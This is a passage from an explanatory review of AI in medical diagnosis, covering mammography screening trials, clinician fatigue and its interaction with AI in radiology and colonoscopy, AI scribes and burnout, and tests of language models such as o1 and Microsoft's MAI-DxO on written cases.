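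Ordinary programmes elsewhere have had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. In Denmark's programme, the reading workload fell by a third after AI was introduced. Neither study randomised women, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of AI alone varied so widely between studies that an average is a poor guide to how a system will perform in a new programme. They recommend that each programme test a system locally before starting to use it.

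### AI in the second reader's place

A programme can also keep double reading and use the AI as the second reader. The AI's assessment then counts as a separate reading, and someone has to settle the cases where it differs from the human reader's. In MASAI the AI's assessment did not count as a separate reading, which helps to explain why consensus meetings did not become more common.

Warren and colleagues examined what happens at arbitration. They used an AI system from Google (version 1.2) and the stored mammograms and records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, with most of the mammograms from 2016. They excluded cases the AI could not handle, such as women with breast implants or mammograms with more or fewer than four images, and a few incomplete records, which left 45,602 women.

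For each woman, the researchers compared double reading based on both human readers' original decisions with a version that replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Whenever either version called for arbitration, two readers from a group of 22 reviewed the case afresh. They saw the current mammogram, any earlier one and the two opinions, including boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas.

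With the AI, human readers had 46% fewer mammograms to read, after allowing for the cases the AI could not handle. But arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The size of the increase depended on local rules. Arbitrations more than doubled at the centre that sends only disagreements to arbitration, but rose by 22% at the centre that already reviews every recall, including those on which both readers agree.

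Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would still fall by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Applying that assumption directly to their overall counts gives a saving of only about a third.

The final decisions were about equally accurate. After arbitration, reading with the AI had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for two human readers. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, including interval cancers and those found at the next screening round three years later. Many of these could not have been seen at the time.

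The AI had flagged some of these later cancers. Before arbitration, at least one reader had flagged 32% of the women with interval cancers when the AI was the second reader, compared with 15% when both readers were human. For cancers found at the next round, the figures were 34% and 13%. Arbitration removed most of this difference. The AI version recalled only 9% of the women with interval cancers and 8% of those with cancers found at the next round, compared with 6% of each group in the human version.

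They overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Thirteen of these cancers were found at the original screening, 28 between screening rounds and 52 at the next round.

Part of the explanation is that the AI often flagged a woman who had cancer but marked the wrong area. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those 84, the AI had boxed only other areas, so an arbitrator who judged the boxed tissue harmless may well have been right about that tissue. In another 20, the AI had boxed the cancer but also other areas, which may have made the correct box less convincing. The AI gave no reason for its boxes and did not show how confident it was in each.

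Earlier images probably played a part too. If a faint spot looks the same as it did three years ago, a radiologist has reason to think it harmless, because cancers usually grow. The AI analysed only the current mammogram, so it could not make this comparison. About three quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI. When one of the 93 had an earlier mammogram, the arbitrators reported that it had changed their decision roughly two thirds of the time. More than half of the readers said afterwards that they considered the AI unreliable when earlier images were available. Clinicians can add this comparison, but here it may have led them to dismiss slow-growing cancers.

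Even so, the arbitrators had good reason to be sceptical. They overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, sparing about 25 women an unnecessary recall for each of the 93 women they turned away who had cancer or later developed it. By comparison, ordinary screening at these centres produced fewer than five false alarms for each cancer among the women recalled. Recalling all 93 women would not necessarily have led to 93 earlier diagnoses, because further tests might not have found a cancer that was still tiny, particularly if the AI had pointed to the wrong place.

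A better AI could change this balance. Warren and colleagues suggest that it should analyse earlier images, draw fewer false boxes and show its confidence in each box. They also suggest telling readers which areas the AI flagged in the past turned out to be cancer, so they can learn when to trust it.

The wider evidence favours using AI for triage, as in MASAI, over simply replacing the second reader. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations. Triage cut the number of initial readings by 44–70% and recalls by 11%, without reducing cancer detection. Replacing the second reader also preserved detection, but its effect on recalls varied, and Sossavi and colleagues caution that it may just move work to arbitration. Eleven of the 13 studies neither randomised women nor followed a planned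 trial of this kind; most simulated the new workflow on old readings.

A much larger trial is under way in the UK to test whether AI can replace the second human reader of mammograms. It will involve about 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

### From readings to working hours

Readings vary in length, and Lång and colleagues estimated the time saved in the MASAI trial rather than measuring it. Assuming that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, they calculated that the AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work across the first 80,000 women.

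*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) makes a similar estimate for the whole of Norway. The Norwegian programme screened about 247,000 women in 2024, and two radiologists read each mammogram. At one minute per reading, that comes to about 8,200 hours. Hovda and colleagues assumed that a radiologist works seven hours a day, 180 days a year, after allowing for training, meetings, breaks and sick leave. The reading therefore took 6.5 person-years.

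If an AI replaced one of the two radiologists for every mammogram, it would save half of this, or 3.3 person-years. Norway's breast centres have 70.7 full-time radiologist positions, so screen reading takes up only about 9% of the radiologists' work, and halving it would free 4.5%. They spend the rest of their time on tasks such as consensus meetings, examining recalled women and diagnosing patients who come with symptoms.

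The true saving may be smaller still. The programme's computers recorded a mean reading time of 41 seconds and a median of 25. Using the mean, the saving would be about 2.2 person-years. Hovda and colleagues rounded up to a minute because some of the work happens outside the recorded time.

Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman, the same as for 60 readings. A small change in the recall rate can therefore affect radiologists' time more than a large change in the amount of reading. The table uses their figures to show what would happen if AI replaced one reader and the recall rate either stayed at 3.2% or rose to 5.5%.

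| Person-years of radiologists' work | Reading | Consensus | Recalled women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, 3.2% recalled | 6.5 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| One radiologist and AI, 3.2% recalled | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| One radiologist and AI, 5.5% recalled | 3.3 | 2.9 | 10.8 | 17.0 |

The higher recall rate would add 4.6 person-years of work, more than the 3.3 saved. The added work would equal the saving at a recall rate of about 4.8%. Discussing more mammograms at consensus meetings would also reduce the saving. In Norway, every mammogram that either reader finds suspicious is discussed, much like at the second of Warren's centres. If these discussions increased by 22%, as they did at that centre, they would take about 0.6 more person-years, or a fifth of what the AI saved.

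Recalls could jump to 5.5%, but prospective studies so far have found little or no increase. In MASAI, the AI group had 83 more recalls and about 48,000 fewer readings. Under the Norwegian assumptions of an hour per recall and a minute per reading, the extra recalls would take 83 hours and the avoided readings would save about 800. Programmes therefore have a good chance of saving time if they limit any increase in recalls, although they must also pay for the software, connect it to their computer systems and keep checking its performance.

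An AI that only marks findings may save no reading time. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study in which radiologists were slightly more accurate with AI support but took just under two and a half minutes per case with or without it. To free time, a screening programme must use the AI to eliminate a radiologist's reading, and even then the saving is modest if radiologists spend most of their time on other work. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers.

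### Images that no clinician reads

The next step would be to let the AI clear some images alone. The low-scoring mammograms in MASAI are obvious candidates, because radiologists read more than 30,000 of them to find six cancers. But simulations suggest that its safety depends on how many images the AI clears. Sossavi and colleagues describe a Swedish simulation in which the AI cleared about half of 14,772 examinations and two radiologists read the rest. Detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000, a loss of about six cancers, while recalls fell from 3.6% to 2.8%. In a Danish simulation on 114,421 mammograms, the AI cleared the lowest-scoring ones, recalled the women with the highest scores and left the rest to two radiologists. Detection barely changed, from 6.91 to 6.81 per 1,000.

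The law may not yet allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone in European screening. Hovda and colleagues understand the EU's AI Act to require that humans oversee AI decisions in health care. They add that "oversight" still needs to be defined, and that the definition might eventually permit AI to read these mammograms alone.

Some AI systems already have permission to work without a clinician reading the images. Oxipit's ChestLink, which has the CE certificate that a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, reports some normal chest X-rays by itself and leaves all other X-rays to radiologists. According to Ulas Bagci's commentary *Beyond autonomy* (2026), it has 99.9% sensitivity and can report 36.4% of normal X-rays alone. Bagci opposes autonomous AI for complex diagnoses but accepts it for simple, low-risk sorting of this kind.

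The Danish study the commentary refers to, by Plesner and colleagues (2023), found somewhat lower figures. Among 1,529 hospital patients, the AI identified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. It missed so few because it rarely cleared an X-ray as normal. It cleared only 28% of the normal X-rays, which was 7.8% of the total because most of these patients had abnormal ones. The time saved would be greater in a clinic where most X-rays are normal.

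Autonomous reading has a longer history in diabetic eye screening. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and early treatment can prevent blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the retina in a primary care office and decides without a clinician's interpretation whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. The decision drew on a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, which Abràmoff and colleagues published the same year. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for retinopathy that was more than mild.

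IDx-DR therefore missed about one in eight patients who needed a referral, a much higher share than ChestLink missed in Denmark. But the misses have different consequences, because ChestLink replaces a radiologist's report, whereas IDx-DR can reach people who might otherwise have no eye examination that year. Patients it misses can be tested again at their next examination. However, IDx-DR looks only for diabetic retinopathy, so a negative result does not rule out glaucoma or other eye diseases that a specialist might have noticed.

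## Do tired clinicians miss more, and does AI make up for it?

Software analyses a scan the same way whatever the hour and however many it has already processed. Clinicians get tired, so AI might be most useful at the end of a long day or night. That is true only if clinicians miss more when they are tired and the AI finds what they missed.

In *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection on CT*, Sun, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied 243 patients with chest injuries at a Beijing hospital. A commercial AI system from 2022 got 67–78% of the rib findings right, with no significant difference between times of day. Pairs of radiologists got 41–64% right, and their accuracy varied with the time of day. They did worst from 9 to 11 in the morning, when they also had the most findings to report, and better at the end of the afternoon. Tiredness is therefore a poor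 explanation for why their accuracy varied more than the AI's.

Tiredness can mean a lack of sleep, a long stretch at one task or a long run of decisions. Researchers have mostly studied these separately, and their results differ.

### Nights and long shifts

The clearest evidence of harm from lost sleep comes from an experiment described in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025). Radiologists looked for fractures in 20 bone X-rays at the end of a nine-hour day shift and again at the end of a nine-hour night shift. They were less accurate after the night shift, even though they spent 36 seconds on each case instead of 25. They also took 15 seconds instead of 11 to first look at a fracture.

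In ordinary work the effect is much smaller. Researchers usually measure it by counting major discrepancies, which are differences between two readings that could affect the patient's care. For X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT scans, one large study found a rate of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight, or one extra error per 10,000 examinations. For MRI and CT scans of the blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15% to 0.23%, or eight extra errors per 10,000. These rates leave out errors that nobody noticed, so the true effect could be larger.

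The length of the shift may matter more than the time of day. In a study of 2.9 million examinations, errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review of this research, describes a smaller study of ten trainees who worked shifts of more than ten hours. Their reports from the last two hours had major discrepancies 2% of the time, compared with 1% for earlier ones.

Other hospitals have found no such decline. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists through analysis of correction* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 8,338 emergency reports by junior radiologists in Shanghai. Senior radiologists corrected 22% of the reports from night shifts and 25% of those from day shifts, a difference that chance could explain. In both kinds of shift, they corrected fewer reports from the second half than from the first.

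That doesn't mean the junior radiologists improved as they tired. They had about 10 reports an hour to write in the second half of the night, compared with 30 in the first, and had rested for at least 24 hours before the shift. The senior radiologists also worked shifts, so they may have let more errors through when they were tired.

Aquino and colleagues cite another study in which error rates were lowest between 10 pm and 7 am, even though radiologists had the most examinations to read then. This may be partly because people who choose night work cope with it better than most.

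Sleep loss probably makes radiologists less accurate, but rest and lighter workloads may hide or prevent much of the effect. None of these studies tested whether AI reduces errors at night. Aquino and colleagues suggest that AI could help with first readings and with sorting urgent cases, but they warn that most systems have not been tested enough on children.

### Long sessions at the screen

The idea that people miss more the longer they watch goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators began to overlook submarines after about 30 minutes and aircraft after 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They also missed more jumps after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it has shaped working rules in several fields.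 Airport baggage screeners, for example, take a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where participants know that no passenger or patient depends on them. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, looked for the vigilance decrement in real screening. They analysed the mammograms of 1.07 million women in England, which 360 expert readers had examined during their normal work. The computer system recorded the time of each decision, so the researchers could count how many mammograms a reader had examined since the last break of at least 20 minutes.

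As readers worked through 200 mammograms, which took most of them more than two hours, the share of cancers they detected did not fall. The share of women they wanted to recall dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, which meant fewer false alarms, and the time they spent on each woman's mammograms fell from 74 seconds to 55. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the difference in recall rates amounts to 28,400 women.

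The data came from a trial in which, in one group, the two readers worked through the same batch of mammograms in opposite directions. Both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the order of the images does not seem to explain the result. The pattern also held when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length, so it was not due to fast, confident readers choosing to work longer.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers stayed equally able to tell cancer from healthy tissue but needed stronger signs to recall a woman as a session went on. Early in a session, readers recall women with very slight signs, few of whom have cancer, so a stricter cut-off does little harm. It might do more harm in a programme where readers are already stricter. In Norwegian data on 610,104 women, the number of cancers detected fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women over the first 100 mammograms of a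 session and false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000, or one fewer cancer detected for every 50 false alarms avoided.

The English readers set their own pace and could take a break when they felt tired, so the results do not show what would happen if a hospital made everyone continue for two hours.

An AI that takes over readings, as in the MASAI trial, shortens radiologists' time at the screen, but there is little reason to expect that alone to prevent missed cancers. Consistency is a better argument for using it in screening. The English readers were 44% more likely to recall the first woman in a session than the 200th, whereas an AI applies the same cut-off to both.

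### Long runs of decisions

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears people down, so they increasingly choose whatever takes the least effort. A doctor might then prescribe an antibiotic for a cough instead of explaining why the patient doesn't need one.

Australian general practitioners (GPs) prescribed differently as the day went on. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions Using the Australian BEACH* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) analysed 262,456 visits to 2,909 GPs. With each additional 15 patients, the odds that a GP would prescribe an antibiotic rose by 8.7%, while the odds fell by 22% for statins, which lower cholesterol, and by 25% for osteoporosis drugs. Preventive drugs like these take more effort to prescribe, because the GP has to remember them during a visit about something else, check old test results and persuade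 the patient.

Maier and colleagues expected prescriptions of opioids and benzodiazepines to rise as well, but found no convincing change in either. Their analysis adjusted for patients' age but not for the reason for the visit. If people with sudden infections tend to get the last appointments of the day, antibiotic prescriptions will rise even if the GP is not tired.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied nurses on Sweden's national medical advice line, who question callers and rate the urgency of each case on a five-level scale. Calls go to available nurses essentially at random, so when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap, nurses who have been working for hours receive the same mix of patients as nurses who have just started. The researchers also compared calls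 before and after breaks in busy periods.

They published their predictions before running the main analysis, because there are many ways to find a pattern in data like these afterwards. They predicted that tired nurses would fall back more often on the rating they used most, and would give higher ratings to be on the safe side. Neither happened. In each of the main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. An earlier study, which lacked these safeguards, had found that telephone nurses made more cautious decisions the longer they had gone without a break.

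The Swedish result is the stronger of the two, at least for this kind of work, but it doesn't rule out a small effect, or a larger one in other settings. Neither study measured diagnosis directly. Maier and colleagues counted prescriptions, and Andersson and colleagues did not check whether the urgency ratings were correct.

### Three studies of colonoscopy

Tiredness is more likely to have a visible effect in colonoscopy, because the procedure demands physical skill and close attention at the same time. The endoscopist guides a camera to the far end of the bowel and searches for growths while slowly withdrawing it. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Each extra percentage point is associated with a 3% lower risk of a bowel cancer appearing between examinations.

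Three studies have compared this rate at different times of day, with and without AI, and two of them appear to contradict each other. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Association Between Time* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that AI prevented a decline in Wuhan, China. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) found a decline in Montreal only when endoscopists used AI. The third study is a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025).

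| Study and time | Without AI | With AI | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, early in the session | 13.7% | 23.0% | +9.2 |
| Wuhan, late in the session | 5.7% | 22.1% | +16.4 |
| Montreal, 1st–3rd procedure of the day | 39.4% | 49.9% | +10.5 |
| Montreal, 4th–7th procedure of the day | 40.9% | 39.9% | −1.0 |
| Denmark, before noon | 46.7% | 57.7% | +11.0 |
| Denmark, after noon | 46.3% | 61.9% | +15.6 |

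The Wuhan figures come from 1,780 patients in two trials that the same hospital ran in 2019 and 2020. Both trials randomised patients to colonoscopy with or without AI, but not to a time of day. Lu and colleagues split each half-day into an early and a late session, so "late" means 11 am to 1 pm or 3 to 5 pm.

Without AI, adenoma detection fell steeply, to 2 of 67 patients in the hour after noon and none of 54 in the hour after 4 pm. With AI, the rates in those two hours were 20% and 24%. The larger benefit late in the session is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is based on very few cases, since only 15 patients in the late group without AI had an adenoma detected. Late patients were also more likely to have come because of symptoms or another medical concern rather than for routine screening. Lu and colleagues adjusted for this, but other differences may remain.

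One of the Wuhan AI systems marked possible polyps on the screen. Another monitored how fast the endoscopist withdrew the camera, to improve the view of the bowel wall. Lu and colleagues put patients who had either system, or both, into a single AI group. The results look different when the systems are analyzed separately.

| System used in Wuhan | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 5.7% |
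| Marks polyps | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Monitors withdrawal | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |

With the polyp marker alone, detection still fell by about ten percentage points late in the session. The fall was not statistically significant, but the group had only 268 patients. Detection held steady only in the groups with the withdrawal monitor. This makes sense, because the marker can't detect polyps in a fold of the bowel that never comes into view when a tired or hurried endoscopist withdraws the scope too quickly. The Wuhan study therefore offers some support for using AI to keep the endoscopist's technique steady, and less for the idea that a polyp marker alone makes up for fatigue.

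Huang and colleagues analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal by their order in the endoscopist's day. Of these, 880 used AI that only marked polyps. They suggest that alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after seeing too many, caused the decline with AI. Such systems can also mark harmless folds and bubbles, so an endoscopist might well pay less attention to the markers by the fifth procedure.

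It is a reasonable guess, but the study, a conference abstract, doesn't report how many alerts appeared or how endoscopists responded to them. It also doesn't describe any random assignment to AI. Perhaps endoscopists used the AI on different patients late in the day, or endoscopists with long lists differed from those with short ones. Regular use of AI may also weaken endoscopists' own skill, though that alone would not explain a decline within a single day.

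Chance could also explain the drop in benefit. The abstract reports a clear benefit from AI in the first three procedures and none in the later ones, but the later groups were smaller and their results less certain. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests the benefit fell by 11.5 percentage points, with a 95% range from just below zero to about 24, so the drop could be large or negligible.

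Lagström and colleagues' trial has a better design for this question than the Montreal study. It included 795 patients at four Danish centres, which alternated two weeks with AI and two weeks without. Neither the endoscopist nor the patient chose whether to use AI, although this was not true randomisation because staff knew which weeks were which. The AI system, GI Genius, raised the overall detection rate from 46.6% to 59.1%, and the gain was at least as large after noon as before it.

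That counts against alert fatigue as a general rule. But only about 275 patients had their colonoscopy after noon, and the two groups were not perfectly matched, since the AI weeks had more follow-up patients. Noon is also a rough measure of tiredness, because an endoscopist who starts at one o'clock is fresh. The trial cannot rule out a decline over six or seven procedures in a row.

Conditions at the three hospitals also differed widely. Patients in Wuhan averaged about 49 years old, and many of the endoscopists had only one to three years' experience. Patients in Denmark averaged about 64, and 40% had come because a screening test had found blood in their stool. Wuhan's low detection rate is therefore partly due to its patients. But differences in patients can't easily explain why the rate there fell by more than half within a few hours, which suggests that something about the late sessions,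 such as haste or fatigue, made endoscopists miss more.

In Denmark and Montreal, endoscopists without AI found as many adenomas late in the day as early on. AI still improved detection in Denmark, and in Montreal it did so early in the day, so it must have helped with adenomas that rested endoscopists also miss. Nearly all the extra adenomas in the Danish trial were at most 5 millimetres across, a size that is easy to overlook at any hour, and there was no significant increase in larger ones.

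### Does AI make the work less tiring?

AI could also help by making clinicians less tired, but surveys of radiologists have had mixed results on whether it does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists across China in 2023. After adjustment for differences between the groups, 40.9% of those who regularly used AI met the criteria for burnout, compared with 38.6% of those who didn't. Burnout was more common among those who used AI most, and the link between AI use and burnout was stronger for radiologists with a heavy workload or a low opinion of AI.

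The gap is small, and the survey can't show whether AI use or burnout came first. Before the adjustment, AI users read a median of 131 images a day and the others 100, so busy departments may be more likely to buy AI. A second Chinese survey, which the review *Radiologist burnout* describes, instead found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. It also collected data at only one point in time, and radiologists who found AI exhausting may have stopped using it.

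Some AI systems add work. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that measured workload or burnout with standard questionnaires. In one, radiologists who began using AI for prostate MRI took 23.1 minutes per case instead of 15.7 and felt no less burdened. In another, a sepsis warning system in a children's emergency department raised staff's workload scores from 43 to 57; staff have to check each alert, including the false ones.

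Decision support can reduce clinicians' workload. Paediatricians who used a well-designed clinical guide in simulated cases reported about half the mental effort, and a tool for deciding on massive blood transfusions slightly lowered workload scores. Gong and colleagues rate the evidence on imaging AI and decision support as very uncertain, but it does show that AI's effect on fatigue depends on the task and on how often the software interrupts.

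The results are better for AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the clinician's notes. Early studies reported large improvements. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson et al., 2025) found that burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. But the study had no comparison group, so some or all of the drop may reflect volunteers' enthusiasm for a new tool. In other early studies, most users didn't answer the follow-up questions. Response rates were 30% after six weeks and 22% after twelve at one large health system, and 11% at another (Harvard Gazette, *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology*, 2025). People who had given up on the scribe may have been less likely to reply.

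Randomised trials found smaller benefits. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. Physicians with the Nabla scribe spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the comparison group, while those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot did not save a significant amount of time. On a scale from 0 to 4, exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX Copilot and by 0.23 with Nabla, though the Nabla result could just about be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so heavier use might bring larger gains.

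Oddly, the scribe that saved no time reduced exhaustion at least as much as the one that did. Physicians may find correcting a draft less draining than writing from memory, or listening to a patient less draining when they don't have to type. They also knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers.

A second trial gave 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin a scribe at different, randomly chosen times over 24 weeks. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health* (2026), burnout fell by 20%, and clinicians spent less time on notes and after-hours work. Professional fulfilment showed only a trend towards improvement.

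A much larger study of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions compared those who did and did not adopt an AI scribe. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* reports that adopters spent somewhat less time on documentation but no less time in the record system outside working hours. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, so some of the time saved may have gone into seeing more patients. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, thinks the time savings are too small to fully explain the lower burnout that other studies have found.

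Reducing paperwork is worthwhile in itself, but the two randomised trials do not show that it improves diagnosis, because they measured time and well-being rather than diagnostic errors. Less exhausted clinicians might miss less, though the mammogram and telephone studies give reason to doubt that the effect would be large. Scribes can also introduce errors. Physicians in Lukac and colleagues' trial reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and any that a physician misses become part of the record that the next clinician or AI relies on.

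## How well does AI diagnose from a written case?

Most tests of AI alone start from a written case. Researchers give the case to a model, score its answer and compare it with the answers of doctors who read the same text.

Many of the hardest cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes detailed accounts of puzzling patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, along with their final diagnoses. Developers have tested diagnostic software on these cases since the 1950s.

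### OpenAI's o1 on published cases

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model released that September, on 143 of these cases. The final version, whose title no longer contains the word "superhuman", appeared in *Science* on April 30, 2026, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

The model o1-preview listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. Studies in this area usually count a diagnosis anywhere on the list, which is generous. For a patient infected with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, the model ranked anthrax first, tularaemia second and the correct infection third, and got full marks. This scoring is reasonable for a second opinion, which is meant to remind a doctor of possibilities, but it overstates how well an AI would do if it had to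 act on its first answer.

The model might have memorised some of the cases, because its training data ran to October 2023. It did slightly worse on cases published after that date (73.5%) than on earlier ones (79.8%), a gap that chance could explain. The researchers also asked the model which tests it would order next. In 87.5% of cases its plan matched what the hospital had done, and in another 11% it would have been helpful.

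Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with doctors on written cases that the doctors had worked through in earlier studies. On 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, the model got a perfect score for explaining its reasoning 78 times out of 80, compared with 28 out of 80 for senior physicians. But the model was not significantly better at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss when the patient first arrives, so at least some of its lead was in writing up the reasoning.

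The widest gap was on five cases about what to do next for a patient, where the model's median score was 86%, compared with 34% for doctors with their usual references. In a critical reply, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that this gap cannot be clearly attributed to the model. One plausible reason is that the graders added up points from a checklist, so long, thorough answers score higher, and a model can easily write one.

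### Real patients in a Boston emergency department

Brodeur and colleagues' test on real patients is more informative. They randomly selected 80 patients who, over two weeks, were admitted from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to a medical ward or intensive care. The preprint includes 79 because one record was unavailable. The final paper includes 76, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

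The AI was now the full o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. The model and two internal medicine physicians each listed up to five diagnoses at three points in the visit. At triage, they had only a short note and what the nurse had recorded, such as the patient's age, main complaint and vital signs. At the second point, they had the emergency doctor's history, examination and reasoning, and the laboratory results and imaging reports. At admission, they had the notes of the team taking over the patient, including its assessment and plan.

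Two other physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits, then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. To hide the source, a program reduced every answer to a plain ranked list and spelled out abbreviations. An answer counted as accurate if the list contained the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the visit | Patients | o1 | More accurate doctor | Less accurate doctor |
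|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (final paper) | 76 | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Triage (preprint) | 79 | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation (preprint) | 79 | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission (preprint) | 79 | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The blinding mostly worked. Each grader answered "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists, but one correctly named the source of 14.8%. If both percentages refer to all the lists, nearly all of that grader's guesses were right. Both graders were also study authors, so there was a small risk of bias.

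The model's lead was largest at triage, when doctors have the least information and time. In the final paper, it led the better doctor at that stage by nine patients out of 76. In the preprint, its lead at admission was only three out of 79, which could easily be chance. Two doctors are also too few to represent the profession, and neither was an emergency specialist.

By the admission stage, the records everyone read included another doctor's conclusions. That probably helps explain why the scores rose and converged, and it means 79.7% doesn't measure how accurately an AI diagnoses without clinicians. The triage figure comes closer, though even the triage record included a presumptive diagnosis.

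*Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* reports a similar result for 154 emergency patients from early 2025 at a Zhejiang University hospital in China. DeepSeek-V3 got the main diagnosis right in 90.0% of cases, ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 in 86.0%, and 15 doctors in 77.5%. The doctors were all junior, so the comparison was easier for the models than the one in Boston.

### Making the AI ask for the facts

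The Boston records already contained the questions clinicians had asked and the tests they had ordered. Microsoft researchers turned 304 *New England Journal* cases into a benchmark of step-by-step exercises in which the AI has to choose the questions and tests itself (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*). *Science* published the final version of the paper in October 2026.

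Each exercise starts with two or three sentences about a patient. In one, a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and low blood oxygen, and imaging shows cloudy areas in his lungs. The doctor or AI can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or give a single final diagnosis.

A separate LLM, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request. For example, it gives the result of a complete blood count but refuses a request for "blood work". It does not interpret results or offer hints. The developers used o4-mini for this role.

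At first, the gatekeeper replied "not available" when the published case did not include a result. Players could infer that they were on the wrong track, so Nori and colleagues had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fit the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies questioned eight and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

Another LLM, o3, grades the final answer on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer scores at least 4, and counts as correct, if it names the right disease and the patient's care would stay largely the same. When Microsoft's own physicians graded 112 answers, they disagreed with o3 on five, and thought it was too strict on four of those. This standard is harder to meet than the one in Brodeur's study, because a correct diagnosis in third place doesn't count.

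### Five doctors played by one model

Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has a single LLM play a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish between them. A white cell count, for instance, won't help to choose between two diseases that both raise it.

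"Dr. Challenger" argues against the leading diagnosis by looking for findings it doesn't explain and proposing tests that could refute it. "Dr. Stewardship" suggests cheaper tests that are as informative and vetoes expensive ones that would add little. "Dr. Checklist" checks that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives its diagnosis.

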